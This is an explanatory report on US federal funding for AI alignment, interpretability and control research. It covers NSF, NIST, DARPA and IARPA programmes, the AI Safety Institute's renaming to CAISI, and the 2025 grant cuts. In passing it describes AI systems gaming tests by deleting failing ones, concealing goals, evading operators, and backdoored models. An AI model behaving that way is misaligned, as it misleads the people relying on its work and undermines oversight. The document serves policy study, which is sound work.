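# US federal research funding for AI alignment and interpretability since 2025

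## What counts as alignment research, and how federal money reaches it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The US federal government funds some of this work through grants to universities, contracts with companies and the budgets of its own laboratories. Federal AI policy changed in mid-2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July, the White House published an AI Action Plan, in which it called on agencies to invest in interpretability, control and robustness.

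Nobody keeps a figure for federal spending on alignment research. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a technology policy group, tried to track five years of federal spending on AI research and found that agencies had no standardized, timely and accurate reporting of it. The group put the number of federal AI research programmes at more than 200. Spending on alignment is even harder to identify because people disagree about which projects count as alignment research.

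### The technical terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a coding assistant told to get a program through its tests might delete the tests that fail, so that the remaining tests pass but the program is still broken. Alignment researchers worry most about cases in which a system also hides what it did (deception), or in which people can no longer correct it or switch it off (loss of control).

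Interpretability methods try to explain why an AI system behaves as it does by studying its internal workings or its behaviour. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, computes its answers using billions of numerical settings that no programmer chose by hand. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the model repeats a false statement, suppress that pattern, and see whether the answers change.

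In the federal programmes, AI control means techniques that keep an AI system within its operator's intent. One example is a filter that checks every command an AI agent tries to run on an office network and blocks those unrelated to its task. Congressional staff use the term about as broadly. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a January 2026 hearing, describes it as keeping AI systems in human control. Some researchers reserve the term for safeguards that hold even if the system is misaligned. They would count the filter only if its designers had tested it against a model that was trying to get past it.

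Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack. A car's camera system has some adversarial robustness if it still recognizes a stop sign after someone has deliberately put tape across the letters. Misalignment is different because the problem comes from the system itself rather than from an outside attacker.

### Three groups of research

The table sorts projects by the purpose that the funder or the research team gives in public. The sample projects are invented.

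| Group | What puts a project there | Sample project |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misalignment research | Its stated aim is to understand, detect or prevent misaligned goals, deception or loss of control | A team trains a language model to conceal a goal, then measures how often auditors find it |
| Related methods research | It develops interpretability, oversight or control methods that could serve that aim, but the funder gives another purpose | A team traces why an image-recognition model labels a vehicle as hostile, so that officers know when to rely on it |
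| General trustworthy-AI research | It deals with robustness, security, fairness, explanation or reliability and has no particular link to misalignment | A team keeps a model that reads chest X-rays accurate after a hospital changes its scanners |

A test based on stated purpose is easy for anyone to check against a grant abstract or a programme notice. But people can disagree about how to apply it, because a single grant can fund a tool with several uses. For example, a university group might have a grant to build a tool that locates the internal features behind a language model's answer. An engineer can use the tool for debugging. A security team can use it to look for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker planted during training. An alignment researcher can use it to compare the reasons a model gives with the computation that produced its answer, which is one way to look for deception.

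The Action Plan shows how much the label depends on who is asking for the money. The plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), argues for interpretability on military grounds, because engineers who cannot explain a model's output cannot predict its behaviour, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. That passage does not mention misaligned goals. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, has urged the government to favour interpretable systems when it buys AI for high-stakes uses, and to sign research agreements under which outside experts would attack critical systems to find faults. Work of either kind might expose a deceptive model, but its stated purpose would still usually place it under related methods.

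A method works the same way whoever paid for it, which is a fair argument for a wide count. But almost any advance in understanding machine learning could eventually help alignment, so a wide count credits agencies with work they would have funded anyway. Also, a tool that explains a vehicle classifier has not been tested on a deceptive model and may fail on one.

A narrow count is biased too, because researchers write their proposals to suit the call. Once policy had turned towards security, a team interested in deception had good reason to describe its project as security or reliability work. The direct group is therefore best read as a cautious lower figure, with related methods as a separate and much less certain addition. Some work will be missing from both, since the Energy Department's AI research includes classified projects. Searching for the word "alignment" doesn't help much either,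 because it has other uses. In one passage of the Action Plan, it refers to how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points.

### The four agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods, guidance and voluntary standards. It includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research and education, mostly through grants to universities. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities to carry out risky technology projects with possible military uses. DARPA is part of the Defense Department, which now goes by Department of War, though many of the documents use the older name. The Department of Energy funds AI research through its Office of Science and oversees the national laboratories, which run some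 of the world's fastest supercomputers.

### From a budget request to a laboratory's account

Planned federal spending on interpretability first appears in the President's budget request, a proposal to Congress that provides no money. Congress often departs from it. For fiscal 2026 (1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026), the administration proposed cutting the science agencies, including NASA and NSF, by between 24% and 57%. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, a summary of the final bill, Congress largely refused, giving NASA, for example, $24.4 billion against a request of $18.8 billion. A cut or a new programme in a budget request is therefore weak evidence of what an agency will have to spend.

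The money also needs a legal purpose, which usually comes from an authorization, a law that creates a programme or sets a ceiling on its spending. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, for example, directed NSF to fund AI research. The Congressional Budget Office's guide to budget terms gives the typical wording as "there is authorized to be appropriated", followed by a sum. A later law provides the actual money, and it may provide less than that sum. SCSP found in 2024 that many science agencies were receiving less than Congress had authorized for them in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Congress can also skip the separate authorization, because an appropriation can itself authorize the activity it funds.

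Federal money first becomes available through an appropriation, which lets an agency spend a stated amount. In the fiscal 2026 bill that the House took up on 8 January, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), NIST's main research account gets $1.249 billion. Of that, $405 million goes to local projects that members of Congress had requested, which leaves about $844 million for everything else in the account. NSF's research account gets $7.18 billion. Neither account's paragraph in the bill mentions AI, although Congress can specify uses in the law, as it does in the NSF paragraph by setting a minimum of $118.8 million for logistics in Antarctica.

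The detail on AI funding is in report language, meaning the text of the committee reports and joint explanatory statement that accompany a spending bill. According to *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne, 2023), a guide for Congress, members send the appropriations subcommittees their requests for amounts and wording early in the year, and outside groups send their own letters. The subcommittees then adopt, soften or omit the requests. One such request, the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), asked House appropriators in April 2026 to fully fund NIST's AI work and named interpretability as part of that work.

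Report language does not bind an agency as a statute does, though agencies generally try to comply. Aherne cites a 2018 analysis finding that the Food and Drug Administration followed most of the directives it received, and he quotes House appropriators warning that they may write their instructions into law if an agency ignores them. Congress can also give a table in the explanatory statement legal force by referring to it in the bill. It did so in 2026 for NSF's education programmes, making the amounts in the table legal minimums. The NIST research paragraph has no such clause for AI.

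Under the fiscal 2026 statement, NIST is to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on its AI research and measurement work, while "up to $10,000,000" is to expand its AI efforts through CAISI, Federal Budget IQ reports. The first amount is a minimum, so NIST should spend at least that much and may spend more. The second is a maximum, and NIST would stay within it even if it spent nothing, so describing it as a $10 million grant to CAISI would be inaccurate. Neither sum is specifically for misalignment, and NIST could comply with both provisions without funding any project on it.

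The agency then writes a spending plan that divides its lump sums among programmes. For fiscal 2026, the appropriations committees wanted this plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law. This is probably the easiest stage at which to drop an alignment project, since officials can leave it out without breaking any instruction. Adding one later is harder because the bill restricts reprogramming, which means moving money between activities after Congress has provided it. The first restricted case the bill lists is starting a new programme. The White House's Office of Management and Budget also has to release the money, usually by quarter, and an agency may not commit more than the office has released.

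The agency then chooses among proposals and signs a grant or contract. Signing creates an obligation, a binding commitment of appropriated money, and is the best single sign that a project has funding. If the agency doesn't sign in time, the money lapses. The deadline for most of NSF's fiscal 2026 research account is 30 September 2027, while NIST's research money has no expiry date. Congress can also cancel unused money before the deadline, which is called a rescission. The university receives cash only after the obligation. Budget officials call this payment an outlay, and a multi-year grant normally pays out over several years. A signed grant can still be cancelled, as some were in early 2025.

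### When Congress misses the deadline

Congress seldom passes its spending bills by 1 October, although the process described above assumes that it does. When bills are late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running for a set period. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), Congress passed at least one for all but three of the 49 fiscal years since 1977. Most set a rate of funding rather than a fixed amount. For example, if a programme had $10 million last year and the resolution runs for 73 days, a fifth of the year, the programme gets $2 million.

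For new research, a continuing resolution's side conditions matter more than its funding rate. It typically bars "new starts", meaning activities that had no funding the year before, and stops agencies from making final decisions on new grants until Congress has settled the full year's amount. Agencies can sometimes still begin new work with money left over from earlier years, and the White House (2025) tells agencies in its budget guidance that an activity is not a new start if they already had authority for it in the previous year but did not carry it out.

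Continuing resolutions affected both recent fiscal years. Fiscal 2026 opened with a 43-day shutdown, and the resolution that ended it lasted until 30 January 2026, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026). An agency that wanted to act on the Action Plan in its first months would have had no new money for six weeks and then, under the usual terms of such a resolution, money it could not use for a new programme.

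A single continuing resolution in March 2025 replaced all twelve regular appropriations bills for the whole of fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions*. Such resolutions normally come without an explanatory statement, so in the year when policy changed, agencies had lump sums and little agreed direction from Congress on how to divide them.

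## Federal support before 2025

By the end of 2024, the federal government had been funding research on the opacity and unreliability of AI systems for about eight years, but very little of that research was about misaligned goals. The defence and intelligence agencies started when a typical AI system classified images. NSF and NIST followed in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had made large language models a public issue.

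### Defence and intelligence programmes

DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. According to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit, it aimed to help users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), David Gunning, who ran the programme, listed questions a user might ask, including why a system had not done something else, when it fails and how to correct an error.

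The research teams worked on two military problems described in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. One was to pick out events of interest from a mixture of media, as an intelligence analyst does. The other was to decide how an autonomous system should act during simulated missions. Some teams built models that could explain their decisions, while another studied the psychology of explanation. The developers then tested their systems on people, measuring users' understanding, trust and task performance (Gunning and Aha, 2019, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*).

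In the DARPA programme's tests, users preferred decisions that came with an explanation, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The programme counts as related methods research because DARPA wanted better tools for analysts and operators. Its tests are also not enough to address concerns about deception, because an explanation can help a user without accurately describing what the model computed.

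In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme of general trustworthy-AI research. "Deception" here means an attacker fooling an AI system, as with the taped stop sign. Many earlier defences had failed as soon as an attacker knew how they worked, so GARD's teams studied why models are vulnerable, looked for defences that would hold against many kinds of attack, and built shared software for testing them. The programme produced useful test tools, which DARPA was handing over to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office as GARD ended in 2024. It did not produce a general guarantee of robustness. Researchers can prove that a model will resist some narrow classes of attack, such as small changes to an image's pixels, but not attacks in general.

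TrojAI studied a problem closer to misalignment. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched it in 2019 to detect trojans, or backdoors, in AI models. A model with a trojan behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. NIST tested the research teams' detection software on large sets of models it had prepared, some with trojans and some without. Early rounds used image classifiers, and by 2024 the tests included large language models.

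Two kinds of detector emerged. One looks for statistical traces of a trojan in the model's parameters, and the other searches for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. Both could work well on models similar to those used to develop them, but did less well on unfamiliar ones. Some clean models also reacted to certain inputs as if they had a trojan, which makes false alarms difficult to avoid. IARPA ended the programme after the language-model rounds.

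TrojAI fits best under related methods because, although IARPA's stated purpose was security, the detectors inspect a model for behaviour that it does not normally show. The same techniques might help find a model that conceals a goal. However, TrojAI's testers knew which models had trojans because they had planted them, and there is no such record for goals that a model picked up by accident.

### The 2023 research plan

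In May 2023, the National Science and Technology Council, the White House's coordinating body for science, set out research priorities for all federal agencies in its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*. One of the plan's nine strategies is to "ensure the safety and security of AI systems". In the plan, safety means limiting any new harm that a system might cause, and security means monitoring whether the system is still intact.

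Most of the safety text is about testing large systems, proving mathematically that software stays within set limits, and giving more researchers access to big models. A single paragraph covers long-term risks. It mentions "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" and specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task its designers wanted done. A coding assistant that deletes failing tests is an example. The paragraph describes these risks as hard to quantify and in need of more research. The security text separately mentions "goal alignment" as something researchers still needed good ways to measure.

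The government's plan listed misalignment as a research problem but attached no budget or programme to it. A year later, in the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), 11 of 21 federal bodies reported some work on the safety and security strategy. That count combines safety with security and gives no amounts. The report's budget data separate projects mainly about AI from those in which AI is secondary, so they don't show how much went to safety.

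### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened a grant programme on AI safety in February 2023 with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It planned to spend $20 million over fiscal 2023 and 2024 on about nine awards a year, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. If the $20 million included that money, the federal share was $15 million.

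The call allowed work on misalignment. It listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment, among the behaviours that developers should prevent. It also invited methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. It excluded research on defending AI against attackers, so the programme overlapped little with GARD.

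But the call also required a precise definition of "safe" for each system, the conditions under which the system would stay safe, and rigorous evidence for the claim. The larger projects had to run experiments on a real learning system. These requirements suit work such as showing that a robot will not hit a wall. They are much harder to meet for a chatbot's goals, which nobody yet knows how to specify or measure that precisely.

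NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October 2023, and they went largely to engineers. They totaled $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each. A University of Virginia team planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations until it failed, and then fix the fault. A group from Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked mainly on power systems. Princeton researchers proposed a supervisor that watches a robot's actions and steps in when necessary. This is a form of AI control in the broad sense, so it counts as a related method. Most of the other projects dealt with unfamiliar data, autonomous machines, or safety guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They belong under general trustworthy-AI research.

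Two of the 11 projects come closest to direct misalignment research, judging by NSF's published summaries. A Harvard project on the "near and long term" safety of generative AI aimed to develop mathematical assurances that systems would not stray from their intended behaviour. Researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints on AI programs, and listed alignment with human values among the benefits, along with fewer failures and less bias. The Harvard project is the closer fit, because the other could equally be classed as general trustworthy-AI research.

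The second round had a deadline in January 2024. Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois received $800,000, probably from this round, to detect and reduce unsafe behaviour in language models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes three parts to the project: recognizing unusual situations, answering similar questions consistently, and "Alignment Safety", which means matching a model's responses to what the user wants, especially by avoiding false or misleading information. The professors' example is a medical chatbot whose false answer leads to a wrong diagnosis. That is mostly a problem of error, and a model can be wrong without having a goal of its own, so the label "Alignment Safety" makes the project look closer to misalignment research than it is.

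CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes another project that was not on the first-round list. The project combined two ways of training systems to cope with extreme events and resembles the first round's engineering work.

These grants continued past the 2025 policy change. For example, Augusta University's $270,913 share of one first-round project runs from December 2023 to November 2026, according to the university's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*. NSF has since archived the call.

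### The National Deep Inference Fabric

In May 2024, NSF announced a $9 million award to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service for studying the internal workings of large AI models. Unlike the safety programme, it was a single award for research infrastructure.

University researchers had difficulty studying the inner workings of large models. Companies that sell access to their models usually let customers send and receive text but not see the computation in between. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, but the biggest need more computing power than most laboratories have. A model with 530 billion parameters (its numerical settings) takes up about a terabyte of memory on specialized chips.

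As a result, interpretability researchers often studied small, weak models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers and compared their models' scores on a widely used multiple-choice exam. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, even though far better models were available to download.

The Fabric keeps large models loaded on its own servers so that researchers can run experiments on them remotely. A researcher writes ordinary machine-learning code on a laptop, for example to read the activity at one layer of the model or replace it with a different value. The project's software, NNsight, records those instructions without running them and sends them to the Fabric. The server then runs the model on the researcher's prompt, carries out the instructions at the chosen points in the computation,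 and returns the results the researcher asked to save.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a small example with Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta has released for download. When the researcher gives the model the prompt "The truth is the" and forces three of its internal units, or neurons, to a high value, it produces "lie" rather than "truth". The experiment, which takes three lines of code, shows that those neurons can change the answer, which is stronger evidence than seeing that they are active when the answer appears.

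Experiments do not permanently alter the model, so many researchers can share one copy. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, sending an experiment to the Fabric was also faster in the team's tests than running it on a dedicated machine. The main limitation is that researchers cannot use the Fabric to study the internals of closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, which were the most capable systems at the time. Anthropic had an internal tool for similar experiments, but outside researchers could not use it.

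NSF justified the award by citing the need to understand how language models work and affect society. Its programme director added that the service would help researchers explore what makes the models safe and secure. The award belongs in the related methods group because researchers could use the Fabric for alignment work, such as looking for deception in an open model, or for other work, such as studying grammar.

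The award also shows how slowly NSF can commit the money it announces. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, shows that NSF first obligated $1.6 million for work that runs from May 2024 to April 2028. By August 2025, it had obligated $6.2 million of the $9 million announced.

### TRAILS

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) received more than twice as much as the Fabric. It opened in May 2023 with a $20 million award and was one of seven new AI institutes that shared $140 million, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023). Maryland leads it, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. The announcement names only NSF as the funder, but NIST (2023) says that NSF and NIST fund the institute jointly.

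TRAILS researchers study how the public can take part in designing and governing AI, how to build algorithms that reflect the values of the people they affect, and how people decide whether to trust a system. TRAILS also makes small grants, including a total of $750,000 to seven winners, according to Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI*.

TRAILS belongs under general trustworthy-AI research because it is mainly concerned with whose values a system should reflect and whether people trust the system for good reasons. Its stated aims do not include finding hidden goals or keeping control of a system that resists correction. Its work on values can sound like alignment research, and some of it may be useful there.

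### The US AI Safety Institute

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST several AI safety tasks, including writing guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In a speech in London on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST and asked it to test advanced models, write guidance for developers and improve the science of measuring AI risks. The institute was a technical office with no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

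Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in the fiscal 2024 spending law, which passed in March 2024, five months into the fiscal year. The administration asked for close to $50 million for fiscal 2025, but Congress had not passed a full-year bill by the end of 2024, so the institute operated under a continuing resolution. Its staff numbered only in the tens. A consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups helped it, but the consortium was not a grant programme.

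The institute hired people who knew the alignment problem well, including Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

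Those tests mostly measured whether the models could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. The institute's first draft guidance for developers, in July 2024, was about people misusing models. Capability tests can matter for loss of control, since a system that cannot write software is unlikely to evade its operators by writing it, but they do not show a model's goals. Staff spent some time on misalignment, but the $10 million was not a budget for it.

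### How much was direct misalignment research

NSF's safety programme, the Fabric and TRAILS total $49 million in planned or announced awards, including any philanthropic money. The Harvard and UCLA–Illinois projects are the clearest candidates for the direct group. If each received the first round's average of about $1 million, they would account for $2 million, or 4% of the total. The programme's limits allow them at most $3 million combined. Adding Zhao and Zhang's $800,000 to that maximum, despite the doubts about it, would bring the share to about 8%.

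Other second-round projects might raise that share, but it would be about 16% even if half of the $10 million planned for the round had gone to direct misalignment research. These three programmes are also a favourable sample, because all of them were set up to make AI safer, better understood or more trustworthy. Including the defence programmes would lower the share, because they would add to total funding but not to funding for direct misalignment research.

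By 2024, the federal government was spending a few billion dollars a year on unclassified AI research. Even the generous count, spread over the three or four years of a typical award, comes to less than $3 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of that spending.

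## January to June 2025: staff cuts, cancelled grants and a new name

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, requiring officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to write what became the AI Action Plan.

The revocation cancelled Biden's instructions to NIST but did not close the AI Safety Institute (Fortune, 2025). The Commerce Department had created the institute and was not legally required to keep it, so its future depended largely on the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing (Fortune, 2025).

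### Staff losses at NIST

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February, and its staff took no part in that month's international AI summit in Paris. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources, NIST was preparing on 19 February to dismiss 497 of its roughly 3,400 employees. NIST's probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a post and easier to dismiss than established staff, all expected to lose their jobs. The institute was 15 months old, so much of its staff was probably on probation.

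Axios described the institute as "gutted", but its breakdown of the 497 gave figures only for postdoctoral researchers and the offices running the CHIPS semiconductor programme. On 3 March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number reportedly planned. Axios (2025), again citing unnamed sources, reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff. If that is right, this round did not include the institute's researchers or model testers.

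NIST lost far more people through resignations and retirements. Kevin Stine, who heads its Information Technology Laboratory, told an advisory board in early 2026 that the agency had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office, according to CyberScoop (2026). His laboratory, which runs some of NIST's AI programmes, had lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. Cybersecurity Dive found that the laboratory's Computer Security Division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and soon lost more than a fifth of them.

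Only about 80 of the people who left NIST in 2025 used the deferred resignation programme, under which the government kept paying employees who agreed to quit (APS News, 2026). NIST as a whole shrank by 17%, compared with about 10% for the federal civilian workforce, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

None of these figures separates the AI Safety Institute from the rest of NIST, so it is unclear how many staff, if any, the institute lost besides its director.

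Critics responded mainly to the February plan. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe warned that the plan would severely reduce the government's ability to study AI safety. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) argued that it would also delay the administration's own AI goals. NIST did not carry out the plan as reported, but by the end of the year the agency had lost more people than the plan called for.

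### The revised partner agreement

In early March, NIST sent a revised research agreement to members of the institute's consortium. Wired reported that month that NIST had removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it wanted from members, and was instead asking them to prioritize economic competitiveness and reducing "ideological bias".

The agreement was a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and data with a partner but cannot pay it. The new wording therefore cancelled no grants. But more than 200 organizations learned from it which subjects the government was now interested in, and a university team seeking a federal partner for research on deception had reason to look elsewhere.

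In May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the consortium's name. NIST told prospective members that much of the earlier work would continue, alongside more work on measurement, standards, security and the adoption of AI. FedScoop listed six task groups, including one on risks and impacts and one on chemical and biological security. Researchers could study misalignment in the risks and impacts group, but no group is named for it.

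### Grant terminations at the National Science Foundation

The cuts at NSF took money from researchers, but the agency lost staff first. On 18 February it dismissed 168 probationary employees, about a tenth of its workforce, many of them the programme officers who manage grants, according to AAU, an association of research universities. It rehired about half of them within weeks.

On 18 April, NSF published a new statement of priorities and began cancelling grants. Within days it had cancelled more than 400, and its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, had resigned. By 21 May it had cancelled 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. STEM education accounted for 839 of these, worth $888 million.

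The $1.4 billion overstates what researchers lost, because it includes money they had already received. Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks cancelled grants, counts only the unspent part. Physics Today reported that in late August 2025 the project's database had 1,552 cancelled NSF grants with about $860 million unspent, and another 417 that NSF had possibly reinstated. *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) put the unspent amount on grants still terminated by June 2026 at $762 million, though Scott had also improved the method of estimating it.

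Recent totals are less certain because NSF has not updated its public list since June 2025. Grant Witness (2026) found 19 new terminations in April and May 2026. It also warns that suspensions do not appear in public grant records, so its count excludes researchers whose funding has stopped without a formal termination.

NSF said it cancelled the grants because they no longer matched its priorities. *Updates on Priorities* (2025), a page published by the agency, listed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and misinformation as examples of subjects it had cut. NSF did not accuse the researchers of wrongdoing, and it refused to hear appeals. The same page listed AI as an administration priority, so a project was not at risk merely for being about AI.

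It is unclear how officials chose which grants to cancel. NSF employees told Nextgov/FCW that they did not know who was making the decisions (*NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, 2025). Education Week (2025) reported that slightly more than half of the terminated grants were on a list of 3,483 that Senator Ted Cruz published in October 2024 as examples of politicized science.

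### Which AI projects lost money

Several AI projects lost their grants. According to Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, they included a computer scientist's work on how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and projects to help people detect AI-generated deepfakes. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder had a grant for teaching people about AI, which was cancelled more than a year before it was due to end. She had thought it "totally safe" and received no official explanation, but guessed that it was cancelled because its abstract contained the word "misinformation" (Miller and Zimmer, in *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards*).

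The medical project is fairness research, which belongs under general trustworthy-AI research. None of these projects was about misaligned goals or the inner workings of a model. That fits NSF's stated grounds, since the subjects it had ruled out are close to a study of how a model treats different groups of patients, but not to a proof that a robot will not hit a wall.

Computing was also a small part of the total. An undated table in Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, probably from the first weeks, lists 85 terminated grants worth $44.6 million from NSF's computing directorate, which ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. These were about 8% of the 1,043 grants in the table, and many probably had nothing to do with AI.

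But a safety project could also lose its funding because of where its researchers worked. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports that nearly 200 of the grants terminated by May belonged to Harvard and were part of the administration's wider action against the university. NSF also suspended grants at UCLA on 30 July. Both universities had researchers on the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects closest to direct misalignment research. The totals do not show whether either project lost money. If one did, the university's dispute with the government is a more likely cause than any objection to AI safety.

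### The court rulings

Six University of California researchers sued on 4 June 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (*Thakur v. Trump*). On 23 June, Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore the grants of two overlapping groups of researchers at the university. One group had lost grants because of the President's orders against DEI, and the other had received form letters that gave no reason specific to their projects. NSF reinstated 114 awards by the end of the month. It then suspended the UCLA grants, but the court ruled that an indefinite suspension counted as a termination and cancelled the suspension.

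In August 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about health research grants that a district court probably could not hear claims of this kind, because a researcher demanding payment under a grant is in effect suing over a contract. Contract claims against the government go to the Court of Federal Claims. The Ninth Circuit applied that reasoning in *Thakur v. Trump* on 26 May 2026. It reversed the order for the form-letter group but upheld it for the DEI group, finding that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants to suppress a viewpoint.

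Researchers whose grants ended because of perceived views on diversity have a free-speech claim, but those who received only a form letter have to seek money in the contract court, which does little to keep a research team together. An AI safety researcher would usually be in the second, weaker position. The appeal ruling also weakened the legal basis for the order on the UCLA suspensions, which rested on the form-letter group's claim. The case covers only University of California researchers. In September 2025, a federal judge in Boston set aside the terminations at Harvard in a separate case, and the government appealed.

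### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name it kept until autumn 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set six tasks for the center. The table compares these tasks with the institute's work up to the end of 2024.

| Area | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, June 2025 |
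|---|---|---|
| Testing developers' models | Voluntary access to new models before and after release | Kept, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Guidance for developers | Safety and security, including misuse | Narrowed to security, plus help with voluntary standards |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No longer mentioned |
| Foreign AI systems | Not an original task | Added: tests of rivals' systems for capabilities, backdoors and foreign influence |
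| International work | Joint testing with the UK and cooperation among safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation and securing US dominance of standards |

Testing changed the least. Biology and cyberattacks, two of the main subjects of the institute's 2024 tests, remained central to CAISI's work. Research with OpenAI and Anthropic narrowed. Under their 2024 agreements, the institute was also to develop ways to reduce safety risks, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). In 2025 the department described the joint research as "harnessing and securing" commercial AI.

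Misalignment and loss of control do not appear in the six tasks. The closest wording is "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", which fairly describes what a deceptive model might do. But that task covers only adversaries' systems and is about sabotage by a foreign developer, so it would not cover an American model that had picked up a hidden goal in training.

CAISI could still study the American model under its general task of evaluating capabilities that may threaten national security. The department told it to concentrate these evaluations on "demonstrable risks" and gave the three fields only as examples, so CAISI could study other risks too. A laboratory experiment in which a model deceives its testers might count as demonstrating such a risk. CAISI's managers can therefore choose to work on misalignment, but the mission does not require it.

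Lutnick said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. That describes the institute poorly, since its guidance was voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave a more specific reason in July. He said NIST had lost its way when the Biden administration used the institute to test for existential risk, and that it should return to standards and measurement. Concern about existential risk was more evident among the institute's staff than in its published tests.

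Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, described the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. MacKenzie is right that the testing of American models continued, though the department could easily have ended it. Carvao has the better case on research priorities, since the department removed safety as a general aim and left security in its place.

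The renaming itself did not change any funding. Lutnick's statement contained no budget, and CAISI stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month. The institute had never had a grant programme for alignment research. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, which set out the administration's proposal, named AI as a priority but proposed cutting the agency's laboratory programmes by $125.5 million and 556 positions.

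## July 2025: what the AI Action Plan asked agencies to fund

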